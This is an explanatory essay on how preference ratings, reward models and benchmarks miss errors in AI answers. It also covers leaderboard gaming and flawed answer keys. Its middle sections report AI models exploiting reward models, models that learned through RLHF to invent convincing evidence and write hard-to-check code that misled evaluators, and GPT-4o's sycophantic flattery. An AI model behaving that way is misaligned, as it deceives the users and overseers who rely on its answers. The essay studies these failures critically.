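Interviewing experts after they rate may also make them seem more principled than they were. Lin, Hirota and colleagues examined how well experts' descriptions of their standards match their scoring in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026). Nine experts from language-technology research and the IT industry scored AI-generated business proposals on six dimensions, including technical validity and innovativeness. The researchers then asked them about their background and criteria, and had them explain their scores for several examples.

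The researchers tried to make a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reproduce each expert's scores. In one method, they edited the model using a few of the expert's ratings and a description of the expert. When they added the expert's stated criteria to the description, the share of scores the model matched exactly fell for seven experts, stayed the same for one and rose for one. Adding the experts' reasoning about examples didn't help either.

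Lin and colleagues suggest that much expert judgement is tacit, or that the experts, who wrote down their criteria after scoring, were partly rationalising. Alternatively, the 8-billion-parameter model may have made poor use of the extra text. On innovativeness it matched only 4% of scores, fewer than random choice among ten options would match, so it was probably scoring systematically too high or too low. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about experts, but it is still a reason not to treat an expert's stated principle as proof that the principle drove the scores.

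About three months later, the experts scored some of the proposals again. Of these scores, 37.5% stayed the same, 37.5% rose by a point and 25% fell by a point. The paper doesn't give the number of repeated scores, and as few as eight could produce those percentages. But if an expert's score for the same proposal often changes by a point, a one-point gap between two experts needn't reflect different principles.

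### How to read the pattern

Suppose several specialists in older patients all reject the antihistamine answer, while generalists like its clear instructions. If each specialist independently cites the risk of falls, the generalists have almost certainly missed an error. The specialists' stated reason matters because, as James points out, a homogeneous group of experts may also agree through a shared bias.

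When experts disagree, having them rate the same pairs again helps to find the cause, as it does with generalists. Doctors who object to any answer that recommends a medicine should make the same choices the second time. If one side changes its mind when the other cites a source, the disagreement came from a difference in knowledge.

Adding raters reduces the effect of careless mistakes, but it can't settle a disagreement about what counts as a good answer. Suppose that 60% of doctors think a chatbot may recommend simple medicines, 40% think it shouldn't, and each votes accordingly. A majority of three doctors will choose an answer that recommends an antihistamine 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 will choose it about 98% of the time. The larger panel only measures the 60–40 split more precisely. If the developer recruits at a hospital where the proportions are reversed, a majority of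 101 doctors will choose the other answer just as often.

Experts can disagree about what makes an answer good and still agree that it contains an error. For example, doctors who disagree about whether a chatbot should recommend medicines can agree that a stated dose is too high. Experts should therefore record factual errors separately from their overall preference.

### Keeping the disagreement

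Some researchers object to treating disagreement among experts as a defect to remove. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging experts' scores is a policy choice, because it produces a standard that none of the experts holds. For example, when psychiatrist A gives a response 4 on boundaries and psychiatrist C gives it 2, the average is 3. On the written scale, a 3 means that the response includes a partial disclaimer but is still mildly over-directive, which may not match what either psychiatrist saw.

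They doubt that longer discussion would help. Experts might agree just to conform, and a forced verdict could require one of them to abandon a defensible clinical position. The choice also affects users, since strict boundaries may prevent over-reliance on a chatbot but may drive away people who have no other support.

They propose instead asking experts to declare their outlook before they rate, and keeping the ratings separate by outlook. Developers could then respond to strong disagreement by making the model more cautious or sending the case to a human reviewer. A crisis hotline could give more weight to experts whose approach suits its callers. Lin and colleagues likewise suggest that an automated evaluator should report several plausible judgements where experts differ. More modestly, Kumar and colleagues declined to treat expert ratings as the truth in their study of empathy, because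 the experts sometimes disagreed reasonably.

This is a good case for keeping the individual ratings, which takes almost no effort. Sorting them by declared outlook is harder to justify so far, since the experts' stated criteria did little to help Lin and colleagues' model predict their scores. It could also do harm if developers treat a mistake, such as a doctor overlooking the patient's age, as a legitimate perspective. Even with the disagreement recorded, developers still have to choose which answer a general-purpose chatbot gives the 78-year-old, and Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the right outlook for an unknown user is an open problem.

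## What training does with ratings that miss errors

A reward model turns raters' choices into scores, and training then favours answers that score well. Errors that raters overlook tend to survive this process if the raters guessed, and to become more common if they leaned towards the flawed answers.

### The scores that faulty ratings teach

When raters pick the sound answer with probability a, the Bradley-Terry formula fits their choices best if the sound answer's reward exceeds the flawed answer's by

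gap = ln(a/(1 − a))

In the worked example, the gap is 1.90 for the weak model (a = 0.87). For the stronger model it is 0.36 if raters guess when they see no error (a = 0.59) and −0.13 if surface cues mislead them (a = 0.467).

A gap of 0.36 still favours the sound answer, but other qualities can easily outweigh it. Suppose raters pick the friendlier of two otherwise equal answers 65% of the time. Friendliness is then worth ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62. If the two effects add, a friendly answer with an error beats a sound but blunter one by 0.26. With the weak model's gap of 1.90, the friendly answer would lose by 1.28.

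These gaps are also averages over two kinds of error, and a reward model that can tell the kinds apart will learn a separate gap for each. The generalists in the example see 90% of surface errors and guess on the rest, so their accuracy on those pairs is 0.95 and the gap is 2.94. On domain errors their accuracy is 0.55 and the gap is 0.20. The reward model therefore penalises surface errors, which have nearly disappeared, about fifteen times as heavily as the domain errors that remain. (If it can't recognise a domain error at all, it can't penalise one directly, however good the ratings are.)

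Checking the reward model against its raters' choices won't reveal any of this. Bai and colleagues tested whether people chose the higher-scoring answer as often as the score difference predicted. For models trained only on helpfulness ratings, the predictions were very accurate. They concluded that the scores accurately reflect the probability that people will prefer an answer, at least for answers like those in the training data. But if raters pick the flawed answer 53% of the time, a perfectly calibrated reward model also predicts 53%.

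Bai and colleagues also found that the reward model predicted choices less accurately when both answers scored high. This finding matters more at this stage because training moves the language model's answers into the high-scoring range, so developers rely on the reward model most where its predictions are weakest.

### Random mistakes and shared ones

Collecting more ratings, like using a larger panel of raters, makes the estimated gap more precise but doesn't correct a bias the raters share. With n ratings of comparable pairs, the standard error of the gap is 1/√(n × a × (1 − a)). For the stronger model, the standard error falls from about 0.20 after 100 ratings to 0.02 after 10,000. The estimate therefore settles near 0.36 if raters guess and near −0.13 if they follow misleading cues.

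*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) tested the random case on a large scale. A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for the human raters and labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. The researchers trained much smaller reward models on those labels, used them to select answers to 128 new prompts, and scored the selected answers with the large model. In the noisy version, they drew each label at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so 33.6% of the labels contradicted the large model's preference.

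The best achievable gain still grew with the amount of data, roughly in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. The fit was only slightly looser than without noise, though with noisy labels this curve was not clearly distinguishable from plain log M. So more data still helps when a third of the labels are wrong, but slowly. Under the square-root law, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million multiplies the possible gain by only about 1.4.

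More comparisons should therefore also help with high-scoring pairs, to the extent that these are hard to rank because their scores are close, which is when Bradley-Terry noise is greatest. More comparisons by the same raters won't make up for a lack of skill in telling good answers apart. Aouad and colleagues did not simulate labels that consistently favour one kind of wrong answer, and they leave tests with human preferences to future work.

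### How optimisation finds overrated answers

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers to a legal question cite a statute that doesn't apply, and that the reward model has learned from its raters to score answers with these confident citations highest. The best of 16 answers is then flawed whenever at least one of the 16 is, which happens 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%, of the time. If the reward model's scores were unrelated to the error, the chosen answer would be flawed 10% of the time.

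Optimisation can exploit a reward model's mistakes in this way even if the model's training labels are perfect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) demonstrated this with GPT-3-generation models. The researchers used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised a language model against the proxies using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning.

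At first the gold score rose along with the proxy score. Beyond a certain point the proxy score kept rising while the gold score fell, which the researchers call overoptimisation. For best-of-n, the gain in gold score followed

R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the tuned model's answer probabilities have drifted from the starting model's. α reflects how much early optimisation improves the answers, and β how quickly that improvement declines. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the second d. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using runs with n up to 1,000, then confirmed it with n up to 60,000.

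Part of the shortfall comes from selecting answers whose scores are inflated by noise. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise with the same variance, and both are normally distributed, only half of an answer's apparent advantage is real. This noise would slow the gains but never reverse them. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better across the whole training set, but a model that keeps lengthening its answers will eventually pass the point where length helps.

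Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Four times as much new data helped substantially, but repeating the same data four times made no difference. A penalty for drift didn't improve the gold score reached at a given distance and had much the same effect as stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

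Methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits them when GPT-4's verdicts are used to measure quality. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between drift and win rate but didn't fix the overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

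All these experiments used another model's scores as the standard of quality. In Gao and colleagues' work, that gold reward model corresponds to the raters' judgement, not to correctness. They acknowledge the main limitation, which is that labellers may choose answers that only appear to be what they want, and their setup doesn't capture this. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball.

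If a proxy drifts away from what raters like, a developer can detect it by collecting new ratings, because people will dislike the resulting answers. Gao and colleagues estimate that, for the same total drift d, collecting new ratings and retraining the reward model over k rounds adds β × d × log k to the gold score. But raters who missed the inapplicable statute in the first round will probably miss it in the next, so each round will seem to show that the model is improving.

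Aouad and colleagues cite other defences, which combine several reward models or lower the score of uncertain answers. These have the same limit, because they help where the reward models disagree because they lack data, but not where all of them have learned the same bias.

### Did training teach models to mislead people?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for this effect in people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two tasks with an answer key. In QuALITY, a reading test, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In APPS, a set of programming problems, a model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests (34 on average).

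The researchers tuned one 7-billion-parameter language model for each task. For QuALITY, they tried two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For APPS, they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with only a few simple tests of their own.

People then judged outputs from before and after tuning without knowing which was which. Thirty-five evaluators from Upwork, all native English speakers and experienced readers, had three minutes for each QuALITY question. They could consult the passage, which would take about 15 minutes to read in full at a typical speed. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

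The table shows how often evaluators approved wrong outputs, using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after tuning.

| Task and training reward | Before tuning | After tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

False approvals rose by about 24 points on QuALITY and 18 on APPS, while correctness barely changed. Lack of effort doesn't explain the rise, because QuALITY evaluators used their full three minutes with both models and the programmers spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs. The tuned QuALITY models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The tuned programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one example, the tuned program fooled the evaluators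 and the untuned one did not, even though the tuned program passed only 27% of the official tests and the untuned one passed 58%.

Wen and colleagues presented this as the result of standard training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, after inspecting the code and rerunning part of the training. They found that the QuALITY reward models were not given the passage, so they could score only whether an argument sounded right. The language model received a passage cut to fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as lacking the information needed to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues reproduced the original training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

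They then corrected the version that used Chatbot Arena votes by giving both models the whole passage, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and having the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose to just over 70% instead of staying near 50%, the level expected from guessing. (The paper gives the starting accuracy as 49% in one place and 36% in another.) The reward and the share of correct answers now increased together, so they found no support for the original claim.

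They attribute the original effect entirely to the missing text, but their evidence doesn't support this. When they withheld the text again and kept their other changes, accuracy fell back to near chance, but the reward no longer rose at the expense of correctness, so the newer model or the new prompts must have been enough to remove the effect. This makes the original result look fragile in a different way, because it may have depended on one old model.

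According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers consider the missing information part of the design because people with limited time can't check long documents either. In a written reply, the researchers also argued that many developers lack the computing power to train on long texts. The comparison with hurried raters is partly fair, but a person with three minutes can search a passage for a quotation, which a reward model can't do without the passage. The main text of the original paper also describes the training as common practice, so a reader would expect the model to be given enough text to answer, although an appendix lists the reward model's inputs and the passage isn't among them.

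The QuALITY result therefore suggests that training can make wrong answers more persuasive to people in a hurry when the reward can't detect errors and the model can't find the right answer. These conditions are close to the worst case of the mechanism considered here, with a visible share of nearly zero, so the result is poor evidence that ordinary preference training makes models misleading.

The measurements of people have not been overturned either, but nobody has repeated them. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study, the QuALITY version behind the 24-point figure, or any of the APPS training. They found that the APPS code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. The 18-point increase is therefore doubtful too, though less so than the QuALITY figures, because passing simple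 tests is some evidence of correctness. It also comes from only ten evaluators, and the increase in their overall error rate was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

A further experiment supports a role for the reward. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models improved at both tasks and misled evaluators much less. On QuALITY, part of the drop in misled evaluators came from unconvincing explanations, which often led evaluators to answer "unsure", rather than from better judgement.

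Chandna and colleagues accept the general concern that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented product case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic, meaning excessively flattering or agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

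The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes this reward and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and the company didn't publish an experiment isolating the effect of the new reward. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem more generally to too much focus on short-term feedback.

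Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the model generally looked good, but none of those used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. Users also seemed to like the model in A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new model and compare their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

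OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the good test results and launched the model because of the positive signals from users. It later called this "the wrong call" and said it should have paid closer attention to the testers. It also promised to block future launches over behaviour problems, even if the evidence is qualitative or A/B tests look good.

The decision is understandable, because a vague feeling that something is off is hard to weigh against positive figures from real users, and experts who dislike a new tone may only be expressing their own taste. The testers would have had a stronger case if they had pointed to specific answers in which the model endorsed a bad decision, and a test for sycophancy would have given the company a number to consider.

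The episode shows that user approval can enter training, raise the scores a company uses to make launch decisions, and outweigh a correct warning from experts. It is weaker evidence about factual errors, because much of the behaviour OpenAI describes involved tone or bad advice. The ratings also came from users judging answers to their own questions, not from paid raters.

The fault was also easy to see once many people used the model. Within two days, OpenAI concluded from early usage, feedback and other signals that the model wasn't behaving as intended. A mistake about a drug interaction in a polite, confident answer might draw few complaints, because most users would have no reason to suspect it. OpenAI's account doesn't include counts of factual errors before and after the update, so it doesn't show whether they became more common as the answers became more agreeable.

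## Why evaluation scores flatten while models still improve

Ratings can rise while answers get worse, as with the GPT-4o update that users liked and OpenAI soon withdrew. A new model may also make far fewer serious errors than its predecessor but hardly gain in the ratings. Several such releases in a row produce an evaluation plateau, a period in which measured scores stop rising from one model to the next, whatever the cause. People often take a plateau to mean that models have stopped improving, which is sometimes true.

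### How missed errors shrink a lead

Suppose raters compare a new model with its predecessor on pairs in which exactly one answer has a serious error, and the new model gives the sound answer in 70% of them. Perfect raters would give it a win rate of 70%. Raters with accuracy a overlook some of its better answers and reward some of its worse ones, so

measured win rate = 0.7 × a + 0.3 × (1 − a)

The table uses the two values of a from the earlier worked example. The last column gives the number of comparisons at which a 95% interval around the win rate just excludes a tie. An evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting the lead needs about twice as many.

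| Rater accuracy (a) | Measured win rate | Lead in Elo points | Comparisons needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70% | 147 | 24 |
| 0.87 | 64.8% | 106 | 44 |
| 0.59 | 53.6% | 25 | 740 |

Rater error multiplies the win rate's distance from 50% by 2a − 1, where a is the probability that a rater picks the sound answer. This factor equals the visible share D when raters guess on the rest. At a = 0.59, a model that gave the sound answer in every pair would win only 59% of them, a lead of 63 Elo points. If surface cues lower a to 0.467, the better model wins 48.7% of pairs and appears to trail by 9 points.

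Suppose three successive releases each beat their predecessor in 70% of such pairs, while rater accuracy falls from 0.87 to 0.73 to 0.59. The true score rises 147 points each time, but the measured score rises 106, then 65, then 25. On a chart of the measured scores, progress would appear to be running out.

The formula assumes that both models' errors are equally hard to see. If the predecessor still makes surface errors and the new model mostly makes domain errors, raters might be right 87% of the time when the error is the predecessor's and 59% when it is the new model's. The measured win rate is then 0.7 × 0.87 + 0.3 × 0.41, or 73%, which is higher than the true 70%. So the score may be too high for the release that removes surface errors, and the flattening starts with the next release.

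Most prompts don't produce a pair with exactly one serious error, which shrinks the new model's measured lead further. If only 10% of pairs do and raters split evenly on the rest, even perfect raters would prefer the new model only 52% of the time. Raters with a = 0.59 would prefer it 50.4% of the time, and distinguishing that from a tie would take about 74,000 comparisons. Harder prompts help with any raters, because more of the pairs then contain an error.

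### Four causes of a flat score

A plateau may come from missed errors, but also from a real halt in progress, a faulty answer key (the answers recorded as correct, which evaluators use to score a model) or differences in taste. For example, if 60% of voters prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, a model that writes short answers can't score above 60% against an equally accurate rival that writes long ones. It will tie with an equally accurate rival that also writes short ones.

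| Cause | What an evaluator would observe |
| --- | --- |
| No real progress | Experts count as many serious errors in the new model's answers as in the old one's, and scores on fresh tests with checkable answers are flat too |
| Raters miss the difference | Experts count fewer serious errors in the new model's answers, but generalists split almost evenly on the same pairs and miss planted errors |
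| Faulty answer key | Strong models fail the same questions, and experts who work through those questions find the key at fault |
| Differing taste | Experts find few serious errors in either answer, and raters repeat their own earlier choices but disagree with each other |

The causes can occur together, although errors in an answer key can't affect a plain preference vote, which doesn't use one. Test scores also flatten when models answer nearly every question correctly, but this case is recognizable because the scores are close to 100%.

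The experts need to count errors on the same prompts the raters judged, because a model may improve greatly at mathematics and not at all at the travel questions the raters ask. A flat vote score would then be correct.

### Gains that voters gave for other reasons

Vote scores can also change a lot when accuracy may not have. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena (now Arena). The public release ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons, in which its answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said in a podcast interview quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta had not tuned the released model for the leaderboard, "so it's further down".

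Style control, the statistical correction for length and layout, moved the experimental version only from second to fifth. Either the correction missed most of what voters liked, such as tone, or the customised model was more pleasant or helpful in conversation. We can't tell which from the votes, because nobody counted the errors in the two versions' answers. The drop of 30 places was also less dramatic than it looks. The Decoder points out that neighbouring models often differ by tiny margins, and that the same list placed the older Qwen 2.5 above Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

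The released model looks better on tests with fixed answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many such tests into one index. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* lists the model as 15th of 101 at release. The two lists cover different models, so 15th and 32nd aren't directly comparable.

Developers could also gain by anonymously entering many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, seeing which one voters liked best, and withdrawing the rest without publishing their scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) identified 27 variants that Meta tested privately on the site before releasing Llama 4.

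The researchers measured how much luck this allows by entering the same model, Aya Vision 8B, twice without telling the site. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance easily explains the 17-point gap. With that margin, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. When a is 0.59, a real 147-point lead shrinks to 25 points, which is only slightly more than that error. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

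Willison quotes the site's reply that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. He objects that companies can still use the private scores to choose which model to release. If people keep voting on the released model, the effect of early luck will fade, but any advantage from style will remain, since the company chose the model partly for its style.

In another experiment, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of data and compared them with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of difficult prompts from the site's users. GPT-4o judged the answers in place of people.

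| Share of training data from the site | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise in win rate corresponds to about 200 Elo points, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, meaning the model learned the peculiarities of one test rather than a general skill. Prompts do recur on the site, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. But a model that learns to answer the kinds of questions people bring to a chatbot has learned something useful that a multiple-choice exam might not measure.

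*The Leaderboard Illusion* discloses that many of its authors work at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes some of the paper's claims and explains that the site shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, to improve the user's experience. LMArena's September 2025 policy restricts the leaderboard to generally available models.

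Changes in the models and prompts also weaken comparisons over several years. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped receiving votes while the prompts kept changing. The share of prompts in Russian, for instance, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. An old model's score therefore reflects old prompts. In a simulation with four models and a gradual shift between two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the final order of the others. A long flat stretch in the scores could therefore come partly from changes in which models were compared and on which prompts.

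### Whether expert prompts separate models better

If ordinary votes hide real differences, votes on hard questions from people who know the subject should reveal them. LMArena introduced a ranking based on such prompts in November 2025. In LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, which covers 139 models with style control applied, the clearest example is a pair that ordinary voters couldn't separate:

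| | General prompts | Expert prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1460 | 1545 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1440 |

A 5-point deficit for Opus becomes a 105-point lead, which corresponds to winning about 65% of comparisons. LMArena concludes that the expert ranking separates the best models much better because experts have higher standards.

The changes for other models partly support this. Recent reasoning models from OpenAI gained 14 to 35 points on expert prompts, whereas the GPT-4 family lost 13 to 39 and Google's small open Gemma models lost 33 to 70. These shifts widen the gap between strong and weak models. But Gemini 3 Pro gained only 9 points, while the older Gemini 2.5 models gained 14 to 40, so any lead it had over them shrank. LMArena reports each model's gain or loss and a selection of pairs, but no overall measure of how widely scores spread in each ranking. The expert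 ranking probably separates old models from new ones more widely, but it is still unclear whether it does so among the leading models in general.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the voters' expertise, because the prompts change too. Harder prompts would separate models even with the same voters, since they leave more room for serious errors. Missed errors also can't easily explain the whole change in the Opus and Grok example. General voters would have to be close to guessing throughout to turn a 105-point lead into a tie. It seems more likely that the two models are about equally good at everyday requests. Having generalists vote on the expert prompts would separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the prompts.

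Surge AI reviewed 500 LMArena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Taken at face value, that would mean the voters did no better than chance. However, Surge sells human ratings to AI developers, so it benefits if free votes look bad, and some of the disagreement may have been about taste.

### A ceiling set by readers

When people want different things, a model can agree with them only up to a limit, however much it improves. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, measured such a limit for choosing the important sentences in a text, a task with no correct answer. They used 120 web documents that people had highlighted for their own purposes on a platform one of the researchers operates. Eighteen language models ranked every sentence in these documents by importance, and the researchers kept the top fifth.

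In the median document, that meant 14 sentences out of 70. Two readers shared 4.1 of their 14, but about 3.5 of those would have matched anyway, because readers tend to mark sentences in similar positions and of similar length. Dividing the remaining 0.6 by 14 gives an excess agreement of 0.040.

| Comparison | Excess agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Two readers | 0.040 |
| Typical model of 2024 and a reader | 0.013 |
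| Typical model of 2026 and a reader | 0.037 |
| Best of the 18 models (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and a reader | 0.047 |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 | 0.203 |

No model agreed with readers detectably more than readers agreed with each other. Four OpenAI models released after the main analysis scored between 0.029 and 0.042, and the newer ones were not consistently better than the older ones. A developer who measured quality by agreement with readers would therefore have seen scores nearly triple over two years and then level off.

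A model can agree with a reader more closely than a second reader does by matching what readers have in common rather than their individual quirks, as an average of several raters does. The consensus of six readers agreed with one further reader at about 0.056, which Nakayashiki and Watanabe treat as the ceiling, although only 15 documents had enough readers to estimate it. The best model reached 84% of that figure and the median model 37%. Differing taste is therefore a plausible limit on the leading models' scores, but it is a poor explanation for a plateau among average models.

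Some of the limit may come from readers' inconsistency rather than their taste. Two random draws from the same reader's highlights agreed at 0.239, but both draws came from a single reading, so this figure doesn't measure how much a reader's choices vary between readings. Nakayashiki and Watanabe cite a 1961 experiment in which people's choices changed when they selected sentences a second time.

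Agreement between models kept growing, from 0.056 for pairs from 2024 to 0.178 for pairs from 2026. The method explains part of the contrast with people. When a reader highlighted too many sentences, the researchers removed some at random, but they kept each model's top choices. When they removed the models' choices at random too, agreement between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.203 to 0.122, which is still three times the human figure. The models also had an instruction that the readers weren't given. Growing agreement among models isn't a measure of progress, because nothing makes their choice of sentences more correct than the readers'.

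Highlighting is also different from choosing between two answers, so 0.040 can't be used to estimate where preference ratings level off. The even split among experts on MultiPref and the split among psychiatrists over disclaimers suggest that preference ratings have a ceiling too.

### When experts get the answer key wrong

A test with an answer key avoids both overlooked errors and differences in taste, provided the key is right. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard programming test, gives a model the description of a real problem in an open-source Python project and runs hidden tests on its fix. To build it in 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems and kept 500.

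By early 2026 scores on SWE-bench Verified were flattening, with the best rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they found. At least 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in the tests or the description.

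In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix didn't need. For one problem, the tests import a function called get_annotation, which the description doesn't mention, so a working fix with a different function name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't ask for. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three bugs.

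The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI checked, which were ones a model had struggled with. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set of 500. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%, so a model at 80.9% may have had little left to gain. As models solve the sound problems, the flawed ones make up a growing share of the failures, by the same arithmetic as with surface errors.

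A second fault, memorization, pushed scores up. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one case its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the description left out, along with the software version that introduced it. All three models that OpenAI probed, including one from Anthropic and one from Google, could reproduce some of the original fixes or descriptions, evidently because they had seen them in training. Flawed tests lowered scores and memorization raised them, so neither a rise nor a plateau was strong evidence about programming skill.

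OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. According to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, the company later found about 30% of that test's 731 public tasks were also broken.

Even mathematics benchmarks, where an answer is right or wrong, can contain many errors. FrontierMath is a set of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A human review then found more, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the final figure at 42%. Of 350 problems, Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12.

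Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's announcements, reports that the corrections raised all models' scores and left the rankings broadly similar. If all these errors had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, a flawless mathematician would have scored 58% on the old version, and a 10-point lead on sound problems would have appeared as about 6 points. Such errors lower all scores and compress the gaps between models, but they needn't change the models' order.

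The engineers and mathematicians who approved these problems knew their fields, but checking that a problem is fair takes different work from solving it. It is hard to notice that a test rejects valid solutions until someone submits one. Better models probably helped expose the flaws by producing correct answers that didn't match the answer keys.

### Progress on checkable tests

Even with these faults, scores on tests with checkable answers have risen too much to fit a general halt in progress. The most striking case is Tier 4, the hardest section of FrontierMath. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5% at the launch in July 2025 and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The first score is on the original 50 problems, and the second is on a revised set, after Epoch had removed 7 problems and corrected 12.

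The corrections can explain only part of the rise. A score of 5% on 50 problems means two or three correct answers. Even if the best model of 2025 had also solved all 12 problems whose errors Epoch later fixed, it would have scored about 15 out of 43, or 35%. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of the problems, which is a reason for caution about its own model's score.

Results on broader measures are similar. Llama 4 Maverick ranked 15th on Epoch's index when it appeared and has since dropped to 160th of 248 models. It scored 6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult questions written by experts, and the best model now scores 55%.

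Signs of progress also appear outside tests. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Some of that increase may reflect mathematicians growing more willing to disclose their AI use.

These gains do not prove that voters overlook an improvement when two new models tie on Arena. Computers can check answers in mathematics and programming, which also makes it easier to train models in those fields. A model that has mastered research mathematics may still give the same advice about insomnia as its predecessor. Showing that the voters missed something would require experts to count the serious errors in both models' answers to the voters' own prompts.

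## Expert raters, rubrics and checkable answers

Experts can determine which of two models makes fewer errors by counting the errors in a sample of answers, but training needs far more judgements than that. A developer can pay experts to choose between answers, or to write down what a good answer must contain so that other people or a language model can check for it. For some questions, the developer can run a test instead of using a rater. These methods use knowledge of the field at different stages, so they differ in cost and in which errors they miss.

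### Preferences from specialists

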